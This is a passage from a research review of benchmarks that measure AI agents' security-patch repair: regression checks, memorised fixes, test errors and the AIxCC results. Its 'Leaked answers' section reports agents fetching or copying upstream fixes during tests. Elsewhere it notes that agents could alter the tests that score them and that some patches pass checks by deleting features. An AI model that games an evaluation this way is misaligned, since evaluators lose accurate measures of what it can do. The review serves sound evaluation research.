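Raising the agents' spending limit barely helped. Shen and colleagues raised it from $5 to $25 per task for three agents and recorded the results at each $5 step. Codex rose from 59.2% to 61.5% at $15 and then stopped improving. Claude Code rose from 56.8% to 58.2%, and OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash from 44.1% to 46.4%. The $25 limit cut off at most 1.4% of any agent's tasks, so the agents almost always finished before reaching it. One likely reason is that the PoC crash was the only failure they could see, so once it was gone, they had little sign that more work was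 needed.

P2Patch gained more from its extra spending because the money paid for new attacks, which gave the patching agent new failures to work on. The two studies used different flaws and models, so they don't show that the same method would raise PatchBench scores.

The competition systems did worse than general-purpose agents, even with the same model. Using GPT-5.6 Sol, Buttercup solved 42.7% of the tasks and RoboDuck solved 29.6%, compared with 59.2% for Codex. Atlantis solved 48.4%, although it had four $5 budgets per task and used both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8.

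Shen and colleagues attribute much of the gap to designs made for weaker models. One component of Atlantis can change only a single function per patch. Buttercup produced no patch on 23.5% of the tasks because its search step failed to find the relevant code. RoboDuck ends its run if a patch can't be applied, and the model can also stop when its confidence is low. Stopping in these cases did not make RoboDuck's patches much more reliable. About 64% of its patches that stopped the PoC solved the task, close to the 61% for Codex.

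This result covers three older systems, so it doesn't show that specialised design is useless. P2Patch, which is built around Claude Code, did better than Claude Code alone with the same model. It gives a general agent new evidence, whereas the older systems restrict what the model can look at or change.

### Flaws that do not crash

PatchBench's results provide little evidence about permission flaws, because these flaws cause no sanitizer errors. A traditional check for them compares the application's responses to different users, but Liu and colleagues note that it can show only whether someone read data without permission, not whether they changed it. A patch can also pass any security check for a permission flaw by refusing access to everyone, as some patches in their study did.

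*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, November 2026) tested the newest models on a wider range of flaws. It gave 11 agents 250 tasks covering 185 weakness types in eight programming languages. The researchers inserted new flaws into real open-source projects and wrote working attacks for each flaw. The agents received a description of the system and the threats it faces, but had to find the flaws themselves. A patch passed if it blocked the attacks and the project's functionality tests still succeeded.

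The tests needed several corrections. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues had panels of AI judges examine patches, then reviewed by hand the cases where the judges and the tests disagreed. They added more attacks when a test had accepted an incomplete repair. Some tests had rejected sound repairs because the code looked different from the reference patch, so they replaced those with tests of behaviour. The AI judges' verdicts did not count towards the final scores.

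Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with 67.1% of its attempts passing. The next three agents, which ran on GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder, were all within three points. On C and C++ tasks, Opus 5.5 reached 75.0%, higher than any PatchBench solve rate, even though the agents here had to find the flaws first. Newer models may well be better at repairing memory flaws, but the two benchmarks use different flaws and different checks, so comparing them can't show by how much.

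The hardest classes were ones that rarely cause a crash. For flaws in trust boundaries and request handling, such as trusting data that an attacker controls, the best agent passed 58.3% of the time and the average agent 44.7%. For authentication and login sessions, the figures were 59.8% and 46.5%. GPT-6 Astra reached 79.5% on cryptography and secrets, where failures are also usually silent, so the lack of a crash alone doesn't make a flaw hard to repair. Each of these classes contains only 18 to 28 tasks, so chance could shift a rate by 15 to 20 points or more in either direction.

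## Checking that the program still works

How often AI-written patches break something depends heavily on the behaviour check. In two recent studies, between 4% and 39% of patches failed:

| Behaviour check | Study and patches | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Sanitizer run on legitimate inputs | Shen and colleagues, average of 11 agents | 4.3% |
| The project's existing tests | Le and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 | 5.4% |
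| Unit tests from a newer version of the project | Shen and colleagues, average of 11 agents | 20.1% |
| Comparison of outputs with a reference patch | Shen and colleagues, average of 11 agents | 24.5% |
| Developer's test | Le and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% |

Some of these failures are not regressions, because the program already gave wrong results before the patch and the patch did not correct them, as in mruby. The two studies also used different bugs, which explains some of the difference between their results.

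### Existing tests

AI patches rarely fail a project's existing tests. In a study by Le and colleagues, 106 of Claude Opus 4.7's 112 patches passed. In Al-Maamari's Java study, 79 of the 80 patches that closed the flaw also passed the whole test suite.

But tests can't catch errors in code they don't run. Sarker and Lahiri (2026), in *DEEPDIFF*, give an example from OpenSC, a set of tools for smart cards. One function converts a name into a number and uses the number as an array index without checking the array's length. The upstream fix rejects numbers that are too large. A faulty variant rejects every name the function can convert, including all the valid ones, yet it stops the crash and passes the project's tests.

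The failure rate for unit tests was higher in PatchBench, at 20.1% on average and 10.3% for Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol. PatchBench selects flaws that are hard to locate, so agents more often change the wrong code. Each flaw also sits in a newer version of its project, whose test suite may include tests that maintainers wrote because of that flaw.

### Developer's tests

A developer's test covers behaviour close to the flaw that older tests often miss. Le and colleagues show the difference with a bug in PHP's range() function, which returns a list of the values between two endpoints.

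PHP gives each type of value an internal number: 5 for decimals, 6 for strings and 7 for arrays. If either endpoint had a type number of 6 or more, range() added the two type numbers and treated both endpoints as strings if the sum was at least 12. Two strings add up to 12, but so do a decimal and an array, so range(9.9, []) made PHP read 9.9 as a string and crash.

The upstream fix replaces the sum with a direct check of the types. A more defensive patch keeps the sum and raises an error just before the unsafe read if either endpoint isn't a string. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's existing tests.

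PHP's range() accepts a number as one endpoint and a numeric string as the other. The call range(9.9, '0') should convert '0' to a number and return a list that counts down from 9.9. It does so with the upstream fix, but the defensive patch makes it raise an error. The developer's test makes this call and compares the result with the correct list, so only the upstream fix passes.

Le and colleagues ran the agent OpenCode with three Claude models on their 112 bugs to see whether newer models do better on such tests. The agent had the build and test scripts but no PoC.

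| Model | Stopped the PoC | Passed existing tests | Passed the developer's test | Stopped the PoC but failed the developer's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% | 38 patches |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% | 41 patches |
| Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% | 33 patches |

Le and colleagues conclude that success on the developer's test improves much more slowly than success on the PoC, but their figures support this only between Sonnet 4.0 and Sonnet 4.5. From the oldest of the three models to the newest, the number of patches that stopped the PoC rose by 14, and the number that passed the developer's test rose by 19. Each model had only one run, so small differences may be chance.

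The other conclusion is sounder. A benchmark that only reruns the PoC would make Opus 4.7 appear to have almost solved the problem, but a third of the patches that stopped the PoC still failed the developer's test. The existing tests could not have revealed these failures, since nearly all patches from all three models passed them.

Yu and colleagues got a similar result using developers' tests on C and C++ flaws, but the two studies share an author, Wenxuan Shi, so they are not fully independent.

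### When a developer's test rejects a good patch

A flaw can have several good fixes, and a test written for one of them may reject the others. Yu and colleagues note that developers' new tests can encode a preferred fix or the project's coding conventions. In the PHP example, rejecting the defensive patch is fair because the patch breaks calls that PHP is meant to accept. Rejecting a patch because its error message is worded differently would be less fair.

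Le and colleagues accept that the developers' tests are an imperfect measure and describe the pass rate as a lower bound on patch quality. But they also note that some of these tests are incomplete, so a faulty patch could pass. The true share of faulty patches from Opus 4.7 could therefore be above or below 39.3%. They don't report how many sound patches failed, so the size of the error is unknown.

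Sometimes a good patch is recorded as a failure because its test edits conflict with the developer's. In Fiber, a Go web framework, an agent fixed the root cause and also improved an existing test. The upstream developer's test changed the same lines, so the evaluation software couldn't combine the two sets of changes and recorded a failure without running the test. Such conflicts affected up to about 32% of cases in one full run. Le and colleagues now prevent this error by restoring the original test files before they add the developer's test.

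A maintainer who has just received a bug report has no developer-written test for it unless someone writes one. Le and colleagues also left out bugs whose upstream fix had no meaningful test, so their sample probably favours well-maintained projects.

### Comparing outputs with a reference patch

PatchBench compares what a program produces, such as decoded values or saved files, with the agent's patch and with the reference patch, so nobody has to write expected outputs by hand. Shen and colleagues use fuzzing to generate inputs that crash neither the vulnerable program nor the one with the reference patch. To avoid false mismatches, they run the reference version three times and drop any input whose result varies.

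Meta's AutoPatchBench compares programs' internal states. Shen and colleagues object to this because two correct programs can hold different intermediate values and still produce the same output. Meta's comparison rejected none of the five good patches, but five is too few to rule out this problem.

On average, 75.5% of patches passed PatchBench's output comparison, 79.9% passed the unit tests, and 95.7% ran on the legitimate inputs without a new sanitizer error. Only 63.4% passed all three. The checks often caught different patches. At least 12% failed only the output comparison, and another 12% passed it but failed one of the other two. A maintainer who relied only on unit tests or only on output comparison would therefore miss many faulty patches.

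Some patches changed the program's output without causing a crash. In the Assimp case described earlier, Claude Code's new loop counter prevented the overflow but gave the 3D model a different layout and number of faces. This patch would have passed a test that only checked for crashes.

Other patches deleted the feature that contained the flaw. The nDPI library identifies network traffic, partly from the details exchanged when an encrypted TLS connection is set up. To stop an overflow in the code that extracts those details, Buttercup removed the whole block. The PoC no longer caused a crash because the code it attacked was gone, but nDPI needed that code. Deletion can be the right repair in other cases, such as when a program releases the same memory twice and the second release is unnecessary.

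A few patches added a check that was too broad and rejected valid inputs. Shen and colleagues found this less often than the opposite mistake, a check so narrow that it blocked little more than the PoC.

Without the output comparison, the average PatchBench solve rate would rise from 45.3% to 53.4%. Shen and colleagues read all 18 Codex patches that failed only this check and found that none properly fixed the vulnerability. Fifteen changed code downstream of the root cause, and three added a check that was too broad. The output comparison therefore helps find incomplete security fixes as well as regressions.

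This is also some evidence that the comparison rarely rejects good patches. But with only 18 cases, finding no wrongful rejections is still compatible with a true rate as high as 15%.

Even the full set of checks let some faulty patches through. Besides the 7.1% of Codex's passing patches mentioned earlier, Shen and colleagues found that 6.8% of Atlantis's passing patches left part of the root cause unfixed. These patches changed more of the program's state than necessary, in ways that none of the test inputs exercised.

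### Checking without a reference patch

A maintainer fixing a new flaw has no reference patch to compare with, but does have the vulnerable program. DeepDiff, the system that Sarker and Lahiri published in October 2026, uses that program as the reference, on the principle that a patch should change what happens on the PoC and leave behaviour on other inputs alone. In OpenSC, the vulnerable program creates a file when given a valid name but the faulty patched version does not, so one run with a valid name exposes the problem.

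One version, which runs both programs on inputs chosen for the particular patch, works like this:

1. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 reads the vulnerable code and the patched code without running either. It describes inputs on which it expects the two to behave differently.
2. A second agent turns each description into an actual input, and DeepDiff discards any that crash the vulnerable program.
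3. DeepDiff runs both programs on the remaining inputs and records the values that the affected function writes to its variables.
4. If the recorded values differ, DeepDiff flags the patch and keeps the input so that a developer can see what changed. It ignores differences in memory addresses and in the order of writes.

Sarker and Lahiri tested several versions on 385 patches for memory flaws in C and C++, all of which stopped the PoC. Of these, 134 were upstream fixes or equivalent to them. The researchers made the other 251, all faulty, by altering upstream fixes, for example by reversing a condition or shifting a limit by one.

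| Method | Faulty patches caught | Good patches wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Run the patched program and look only for crashes or build failures | 6% | – |
| Compare the programs on altered copies of the PoC | 10% | 6% |
| Compare them on inputs from the agents' predictions | 64% | 18% |
| The same, but require a predicted change in visible behaviour | 62% | 13% |
| Use the agent's predictions alone and run nothing | 79% | 19% |

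The first row helps explain why so few PatchBench patches failed the sanitizer run. Most of these faulty patches cause no memory errors on legitimate inputs, so a sanitizer doesn't flag them.

Using predictions alone caught more faulty patches than running the programs on the predicted inputs, with almost the same rate of false alarms. But predictions are weaker evidence about any one patch, because when DeepDiff ran the 2,898 usable inputs, the two programs differed on only about 65% of them. Requiring at least 12 predictions per patch eliminated the false alarms but reduced the share of faulty patches caught to 16%.

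Roughly a third of the Opus 4.7 patches that stopped a PoC failed the developer's test. If a third of all patches that stop a PoC are faulty, DeepDiff's 64% and 18% rates imply that about 18% of the patches it doesn't flag would still be faulty, and about 36% of those it flags would be good. A clean result would therefore roughly halve the risk, but maintainers would still need to review the patch.

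The rates may be worse on real AI patches. Reversing a condition is a different kind of mistake from putting a guard in the wrong component, and Sarker and Lahiri included only flaws whose upstream fix is in the same function as the flaw. The patches they tested changed nine lines on average.

Correct patches can also change behaviour on purpose. In another OpenSC flaw, a function released a file's memory after a successful operation and then tried to use that memory. If the operation failed, the function carried on. The upstream fix releases the memory and stops when the operation fails. DeepDiff flags this fix because the vulnerable program had handled the failure incorrectly but without crashing. By manual count, technical limits of the comparison explain only 29% of the false alarms.

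The mruby flaw shows how this approach could favour the wrong patch. When the vulnerable program computes a wrong result without crashing, the agent's guard leaves the result wrong, while the upstream fix corrects it. A comparison with the vulnerable program would therefore accept the guard and flag the correct fix. A maintainer who sees a difference has to decide which result is right, usually from the documentation or specification.

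### Newly introduced vulnerabilities

A patch can also add a new security flaw. *How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?* (Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee, 2025) reports that Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, introduced vulnerabilities at nearly nine times the human rate. Al-Maamari repeats this figure as a claim about AI agents, but the model was not acting as an agent, since it answered a single prompt and could not run code. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), a study of how people use AI help when patching, gives the figure's source correctly.

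Sajadi and colleagues have since revised their paper. In the current version, Llama 3.3 introduced 135 vulnerabilities, about 11 times as many as the 12 introduced by developers' patches for the same issues. The 21,294 issues were ordinary ones from Python projects, such as bug reports and feature requests, so the result does not measure how often security patches add flaws.

Llama 3.3 added a vulnerability about ten times as often as the developers did, but both rates were low, at about 0.6% and 0.06% of the issues. In one case, the task was to strengthen password protection in a project that already supported Argon2, a method designed to make guessing passwords slow. The model instead wrote a replacement based on SHA-256, which is much faster to attack, and added a check that used MD5, an obsolete method. The replacement could have passed ordinary tests, because correct passwords might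 still have worked.

The paper's results for other systems come from a smaller set of 2,294 issues:

| Source of patches | New vulnerabilities | Issues affected |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 2 | 2 |
| HoneyComb | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 3 | 3 |
| AutoCodeRover | 3 | 3 |
| SWE-agent | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 | 9 | 8 |
| OpenHands | 44 | 11 |

These counts don't support a ninefold difference between models in general. GPT-5.4 nano, a newer but small model, had three vulnerabilities and the developers had two, a difference that could easily be chance. OpenHands had 44, but 35 of them came from three issues. In one of those issues, its change was more than 500,000 lines long. OpenHands, AutoCodeRover and SWE-agent ran on Claude models from 2024 or early 2025, so their results are out of date.

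The counting method could make the totals too high or too low. Three static analyzers scanned the files before and after each patch, and a new problem counted only if at least two reported it in the same file. This rule misses flaws that only one analyzer can detect. A researcher then inspected each report and assumed that an attacker could control a function's inputs unless the code clearly checked them, which may count some harmless code as vulnerable. The same rules applied to the human patches, so the ratio between the AI and human totals is more trustworthy than the totals themselves.

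New flaws were more common in patches that changed many files. Most of the new flaws Llama 3.3 introduced were in patches for bug reports that lacked code examples, a description of the expected behaviour, or steps to reproduce the problem. A maintainer could use both signs to decide which patches to read most carefully.

The best figures for actual security repairs come from other studies. In PatchBench, an average of 4.3% of patches failed the sanitizer run on legitimate inputs, from 0.9% for Atlantis and Buttercup to 18.8% for RoboDuck. In 1Password's study of six complex flaws, the graders found a new vulnerability in 4.5% of patches, though they missed many. The PatchBench figure covers only memory errors that its inputs happened to trigger, so a patch that opened a new route around a permission check would not count.

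### How often human patches go wrong

Human security fixes also break things, but the rates are hard to compare with those for AI. Li and Paxson estimate that about 7% are incomplete and 5% cause regressions. They searched project histories for later changes that referred to the same vulnerability or to its first fix. For 14.2% of the vulnerabilities, such changes continued for more than a day after the first fix. They read 50 of these cases at random and found that 26 fixes were incomplete and 17 introduced new errors, with four in both groups.

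Li and colleagues add the two rates and report that 12% of human security patches are defective, but the total is about 11% when patches that fall under both rates are counted once. They also describe the 5% as patches that introduce new vulnerabilities, but Li and Paxson counted new errors of any kind.

Regressions were corrected after a median of 33 days, compared with half a year for incomplete fixes. One likely reason is that users soon notice when something they rely on stops working, while an incomplete fix may go unnoticed until someone looks for another attack.

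People make some of the same mistakes as AI agents. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes in the Linux Kernel* (2025) identifies three common causes of incomplete fixes: the developer was misled by how the crash looked, overlooked similar code in other modules, or introduced a new logical error. The first resembles an agent's symptom guard, and the second resembles the mruby patch that protected only one of several routines.

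Human fixes cause regressions in 5% of cases and 5.4% of Opus 4.7's patches fail existing tests, but these figures do not show that the two are equally reliable. Li and Paxson counted errors in fixes that projects had already adopted, many of them presumably after tests and review, whereas Le and colleagues tested patches that no maintainer had reviewed. The human figure also includes only errors that someone later corrected and linked to the original fix, while the AI figure includes only errors that existing tests could detect. A fair comparison would apply the same checks to unreviewed human and AI patches for the same security flaws, then follow the accepted patches for several years.

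## How far a benchmark score can be trusted

A model's repair rate can change by tens of percentage points even if its ability to fix vulnerabilities doesn't. The rate rises if the model's training data included the fixes, or if the model can look them up during the test or retry after failing. It falls if the test software stops the agent too early or rejects good patches.

Letting a model retry with feedback can more than double its score. When Wei and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro one attempt at each of PatchEval's 230 vulnerabilities, it repaired 52 (23%). When they told it why each unsuccessful patch had failed and let it try again, it had repaired 134 (58%) after ten rounds. A maintainer with a proof-of-concept exploit and a test suite could give the same feedback, so the higher figure isn't wrong, but the model had adjusted its patches to the same tests that decided the score.

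### Memorised fixes

Most benchmarks use public vulnerabilities whose fixes are also public, so a model may have seen the fixes in training. Shen and colleagues looked for signs of this on SEC-bench, where Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of the 300 tasks. One of its patches, for the image library OpenEXR, adds the same bounds check as the upstream fix, in the same place and with the same return value. But it words the error message differently, adds a comment and changes a loop limit.

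A plain text comparison would make these two patches look less alike than they are. Shen and colleagues therefore designed a similarity score for patches, called DiffBLEU:

DiffBLEU = 0.3 × *T* + 0.3 × *K* + 0.2 × *S* + 0.2 × *D*

Each part runs from 0 to 1:

- *T* is the overlap between the changed lines of the two patches, measured in short runs of names, symbols and keywords.
- *K* is the same overlap, with extra weight for programming keywords such as "if" and "return".
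- *S* is the overlap in grammatical structure between the pieces of code around the changes.
- *D* is the overlap in how data moves through that code, from where a variable gets its value to where the program uses it.

The score ignores comments and the wording of messages, and it never matches an added line with a removed one. Shen and colleagues count a patch as memorised if it scores above 0.75. To pass that threshold, *T* and *K* must average more than 0.58, even if the surrounding code matches perfectly.

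They set the threshold using 100 patches that three security researchers had compared with the upstream fixes, then tested it on patches for another 100 flaws. The researchers agreed with every patch it flagged as similar to the upstream fix, but 1.1% of the patches below the threshold were also similar. In a sample of 100, that percentage means at most 13 patches scored above the threshold, so the true share of wrong flags could still be around 20%.

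These are the shares of patches that scored above 0.75:

| Model and agent | Model alone, SEC-bench | Agent, SEC-bench | Agent, PatchBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 8.3% | 22.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 10.7% | 27.7% | 1.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, OpenHands | 13.0% | 24.3% | 0.9% |

On average, about a quarter of the agents' SEC-bench patches closely matched the upstream fix. Almost none of their PatchBench patches did. For PatchBench, Shen and colleagues had moved each flaw into a newer version of its project and rewritten the code around it.

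The drop on PatchBench doesn't prove that models had memorized the SEC-bench patches, because PatchBench also selects flaws whose root cause is hard to find. About 40% of the PatchBench patches scored zero because they changed entirely different code from the reference patch. Some SEC-bench patches probably match the reference only because the fix is obvious.

It is also unclear why agents matched the upstream fix more often than the same models working alone. Shen and colleagues suggest that seeing more of the code helps a model recall the fix. Agents can also test their patches, so more of their patches may be correct, and correct patches tend to resemble each other. Some agents may also have looked up the fix, since SEC-bench leaves each project's full change history where an agent can read it.

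If every closely matching Codex patch would otherwise have failed, Codex's SEC-bench score would fall from 97.3% to about 75%. The real effect is probably much smaller, because Codex still stopped the PoC on 97.2% of PatchBench tasks, where none of its patches matched. The near-perfect SEC-bench score is therefore probably due more to the weak check, which only reruns the PoC, than to memory. Le and colleagues similarly argue that if agents were mostly recalling upstream fixes on the benchmark they built, the agents' patches should also pass the developers' tests, but many fail them.

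Testing on private code can reduce the risk that a model has memorised the fixes, but then nobody outside the company can check the result. As Meta points out, Google's 15% fix rate came from a proprietary dataset.

### Leaked answers

An agent can also find the answer while the test is running. Le and colleagues describe three cases, all with Claude Code and the older model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The first involved xz, a Go library for compressed files. Claude Code has web search on by default, and the agent's first four actions after reading the bug report were web requests, the last of which fetched the upstream fix. Switching off the search tool would not have been enough to prevent this, because an agent with a command line can download pages in other ways.

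The researchers deliberately left the project's change history in place for bluemonday, a tool that removes dangerous code from web pages. The bug report mentioned an earlier, related bug, so the agent looked up the maintainers' fix and copied it almost line by line. This was also the right fix for the new bug. A human developer might well do the same, but the result doesn't show how the agent would handle a flaw with no earlier fix to copy.

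In a PHP case, the researchers recreated a mistake from an early version of their setup. They had told the agent to consult a folder for build instructions, and the folder also contained the upstream fix. The agent read the folder and made the same edits as the fix.

A stricter test of the patch can't reveal this kind of leak, because a copy of the upstream fix should pass it. The copied xz and bluemonday patches passed both the PoC and the developer's test. Someone has to read the agent's log to find the evidence.

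### Errors in the test software

Other errors make a model look worse than it is. Le and colleagues noticed that some runs took far longer than their commands should have needed. Claude Code was sending each command to a second, smaller model for a safety check before running it. The researchers didn't know about these requests, and their set-up had no connection to that model, so each command was delayed by about two minutes while Claude Code waited for a reply that never came. At that rate, 15 commands would use up the study's usual limit of 30 minutes. Large projects need more commands, so the error would have made the model look weak on them.

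Wei and colleagues may have had a similar problem. DeepSeek R1 repaired 44 PatchEval vulnerabilities from a single prompt but only six of 230 when it ran inside Claude Code. Of the 224 failures, 218 were timeouts, so the lower score doesn't measure how well the model repairs code. Wei and colleagues suspect that Claude Code works poorly with other companies' models, but they couldn't confirm this because its code is not public.

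Scoring can also go wrong after the agent has finished. For example, the correct patch for Fiber failed because two sets of test edits conflicted. Even the rarest error that Le and colleagues describe, an answer folder that the agent could read, affected about 5% of cases in a full run, and differences of a few points often decide published rankings.

They also surveyed 13 benchmarks and datasets that researchers use to evaluate AI patches. Six of them, including SEC-bench, leave the full change history in place. None blocks internet access at the network level. Four run the project's tests on the agent's own copy of the code, where the agent could have changed or deleted them. The survey shows which errors are possible, but it doesn't measure how much they have distorted any published score.

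### Faulty tests

Gatti Pinheiro (2026), in *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated*, describes a clear case of tests that rejected good patches. The post presents CVE-Bench, the benchmark mentioned earlier that gives agents no command line. CVE-Bench has 20 recent CVEs from Python projects, about half of them injection flaws.

Two other benchmarks are also called *CVE-Bench*. One, by Wang, Liu and Xiao (2025), has 509 CVEs in four languages. Its best result was 21%, achieved on Python by an agent running on GPT-4. The other measures how well agents attack web applications rather than repair them.

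Gatti Pinheiro, an independent researcher, had planned to use the maintainers' tests but found that many fixes had none. Claude Sonnet wrote the tests instead, based on the advisory, the vulnerable code and the upstream fix. Gatti Pinheiro then confirmed that each test failed on the vulnerable version and passed on the fixed one. This check can't detect a test that would reject other correct fixes, because it uses only one.

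Five of the tests rejected other valid fixes. Correcting these tests raised the five models' scores by 3 to 7 percentage points, which is two to four more passing runs out of 60 for each model. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 50% after the correction.

The correction left the ranking unchanged but made four of the six comparisons between OpenAI's models and Poolside's Laguna models statistically significant. Before it, the gaps between the two companies' models could have been due to chance. Even those four results are doubtful, because the calculation treats the 60 runs as independent when they come from 20 CVEs with three prompts each. Gatti Pinheiro estimates that distinguishing between models from the same company would take about 700 tasks.

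The limit of 20 turns per run also held scores down. GPT-5.5 and the larger Laguna model each ended 16 to 20 of their 60 runs without changing any code. In one run, GPT-5.5 worked out that a program needed to limit the headers it accepts. On its last turn it added settings for those limits, but no code that used them. The run counts as a failure, although a few more turns might have been enough to finish the patch.

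### Models as graders

Running tests takes a lot of preparation, so some researchers ask a language model whether a patch is correct. Wei and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 grade patches from three models by comparing them with the upstream fixes. The graders' verdicts matched the results of the executed tests between 76% and 81% of the time.

This level of agreement with the tests is much less impressive than it looks. Each of the three models had repaired only 43 to 52 of the 230 vulnerabilities, so a grader that rejected every patch would have agreed with the tests 77% to 81% of the time. Wei and colleagues still consider the agreement good enough for cheap, approximate evaluation.

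The graders' approvals were also weak evidence that a patch would pass the tests. The two graders gave 224 approvals in total, but only about 105 of them, calculated from the published counts, went to patches that had passed. One approved patch, for the monitoring tool Grafana, didn't compile because it used a name it never defined. The grader missed this error and praised the patch for building a database connection safely.

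The choice of grader also changes the score. On PatchEval's full set of 1,000 vulnerabilities, GPT-4.1's patches scored 16.0% with GPT-4.1 as the grader and 25.4% with Gemini 2.5. Both graders are old, and newer models may grade better, though 1Password's newer graders still made serious mistakes.

### Artificial flaws

Researchers can avoid memorised fixes by creating new flaws, but results on artificial flaws may not carry over to real ones. *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (Garg and Degiovanni, 2025) compared 15 real Java flaws with 41 artificial versions of them. A small language model had created the artificial versions by altering code that was already fixed, and the researchers kept only changes that made the same tests fail in the same way as the real flaw. For example, one real path traversal flaw was a missing check on a web address,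 and its artificial version applied the check to the wrong variable.

Fourteen older models each received only the vulnerable function and had one attempt to fix it. Between them, they fixed eight of the 15 real flaws (53%) but only ten of the 41 artificial ones (24%). Garg and Degiovanni conclude that the models generalise poorly beyond familiar flaws.

The evidence for that is weak, because 17 of the 41 artificial flaws are variants of two real ones, and no model fixed any of the 17. Excluding those two real flaws and their variants, the models fixed ten of 24 artificial flaws (42%) and at most eight of 13 real ones (62%). That gap could easily be due to chance. Finding a wrong variable in an existing check is also a different task from noticing that a check is missing.

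In Pearce and colleagues' early study, by contrast, models repaired every small constructed program but did worse on real vulnerabilities. Artificial flaws can therefore be easier or harder to repair than real ones, depending on how researchers make them. The recent CWE-bench results rest entirely on artificial flaws, so they may overstate or understate how well models repair real ones.

### Questions to ask about a reported rate

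Le and colleagues want anyone who reports a score to publish the exact prompts, the agent's tools and network access, how the testers prepared the code, which checks a patch had to pass, and an analysis of the failures. With that information, a reader could answer most of these questions:

- Which checks did a patch have to pass, and did anyone read a sample of the patches that passed?
- Did the fixes become public before the model's training data ended?
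- Could the agent reach the web, the project's history or the scoring files, and did anyone search its logs for signs that it had?
- How many attempts and how much time did it have, and what was it told, including how to build the program?
- How many of the failures were timeouts or errors in the test software?
- Did the testers confirm that their tests accept a correct fix that differs from the upstream one?
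- How many separate flaws did the test include, and which kinds did the testers leave out? (Gatti Pinheiro, for example, excluded fixes that needed major redesign.)
- Does the mix of weakness classes resemble the reader's own?

The mix of vulnerability classes can matter as much as the choice of model. If a report gives rates by class, a reader can multiply each rate by that class's share of their own flaws and add up the results. In Al-Maamari's Java study, the overall rate was 24.8%, and a team with only that figure would use it as its forecast whatever its mix of flaws. The class rates from the same study would give about 43% for a team whose flaws were half infinite loops and half XML external entities, and about 8% for one with half permissions flaws and half input validation flaws. These results are rough because the class samples are so small.

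## Deciding which patches can be applied without human review

The main programmes that send AI-written fixes to real projects have people review them before release. The largest public test without human involvement was the final of the AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, when seven teams' systems ran for about 143 hours. Most of the patches submitted by the top two systems were correct, but about a sixth of the winner's and a fifth of the runner-up's were wrong despite passing automatic checks.

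### The AI Cyber Challenge final

In a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, the organisers planted 63 flaws in copies of real C and Java projects. According to DARPA's announcement, *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), seven systems together found 54 of the flaws and patched 43, taking 45 minutes per patch on average. They patched 68% of the planted flaws, or 80% of those they found. Early news reports give the first figure as 61% because DARPA initially counted 70 planted flaws. A project that ran only one system should expect to find and patch fewer flaws.

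The seven teams spent $359,000 in total, including $82,000 on language models, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. DARPA's often-quoted cost of $152 is an average per successful task, and a task could be a PoC, a patch, a verdict on a scanner's warning, or a bundle of these. Dividing the total by the 43 patched flaws gives about $8,300 each. That overstates a single system's cost per patch, because the teams duplicated one another's work and much of the money went to finding flaws.

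The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. CyberScoop reports that they patched 11 of the 12 in Java and none of the six in C. On the planted flaws, DARPA saw similar success in both languages, so the gap may have more to do with those six flaws than with C.

Later counts of the real flaws are higher. In *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC)*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) count 25, of which the systems patched 12. In *Hack to the Future*, Woeste describes how engineers at the security firm Ada Logics reproduced 27 candidate issues before anyone contacted the maintainers. Some needed no security fix. The maintainers of Apache POI, a library for reading Office documents, warn users to expect any type of exception when they process a document, so they don't treat an exception as a vulnerability. A system that applied its own patches would have changed POI's code to fix behavior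 the maintainers had already decided to accept.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how often a patch passed automatic checks and was still wrong. They used the official results for the competition systems. For comparison, they ran Claude Code and MultiRetrieval, a minimal patching agent, on all 63 planted flaws, and two experts read the resulting patches that compiled, stopped the PoC and passed the project's tests.

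| System | Wrong despite passing automatic checks |
|---|---|
| Team Atlanta's Atlantis (first place) | 16% |
| Trail of Bits' Buttercup (second place) | 21% |
| Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 38% (20 of 53) |
| MultiRetrieval with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46% (26 of 57) |

The comparison favours the competition systems because they submitted patches mainly for flaws they had triggered, while the two agents received a PoC for every flaw, including the hardest. Many of the researchers had also been on Team Atlanta.

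Some of the wrong patches would be hard to notice in use. One stopped a crash in an image library but produced the wrong colours along edges, because converting each pixel depends on its neighbours. Others capped the number of iterations in an infinite loop, which leaves the faulty loop in place and may cut off legitimate work.

The contest's scoring encouraged teams to take risks that maintainers of a live project would not take. A system whose submissions on a challenge were right only half the time lost about 6% of its score for that challenge. Theori's RoboDuck, which had a patch accuracy of 31.7%, fell from second to third place because of such penalties but still won $1.5 million. Zhang and colleagues trace most of its invalid patches to bursts on one or two challenges, so the 31.7% figure doesn't describe its typical patch.

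Bursts like these are dangerous in themselves when nobody is monitoring the system. Another system, Lacrosse, produced nothing but PoCs for a single flaw, more than 1,200 of them, after its main scheduler ran out of memory. The performance of Buttercup and RoboDuck declined partway through the final, probably because one version of the network analyser Wireshark needed about a terabyte of disk space to build. Stability explained more of the gap in scores than repair ability did.

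### The same flaws with newer agents

In early 2026, members of the winning team repeated the patching test with ten combinations of coding agent and model (Team Atlanta, *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026*, 2026). Each agent received the code, a PoC and the crash log for each of the 63 planted flaws. It had up to three attempts at each flaw and received the error output after each failure. The researchers then reviewed all 630 results by hand.

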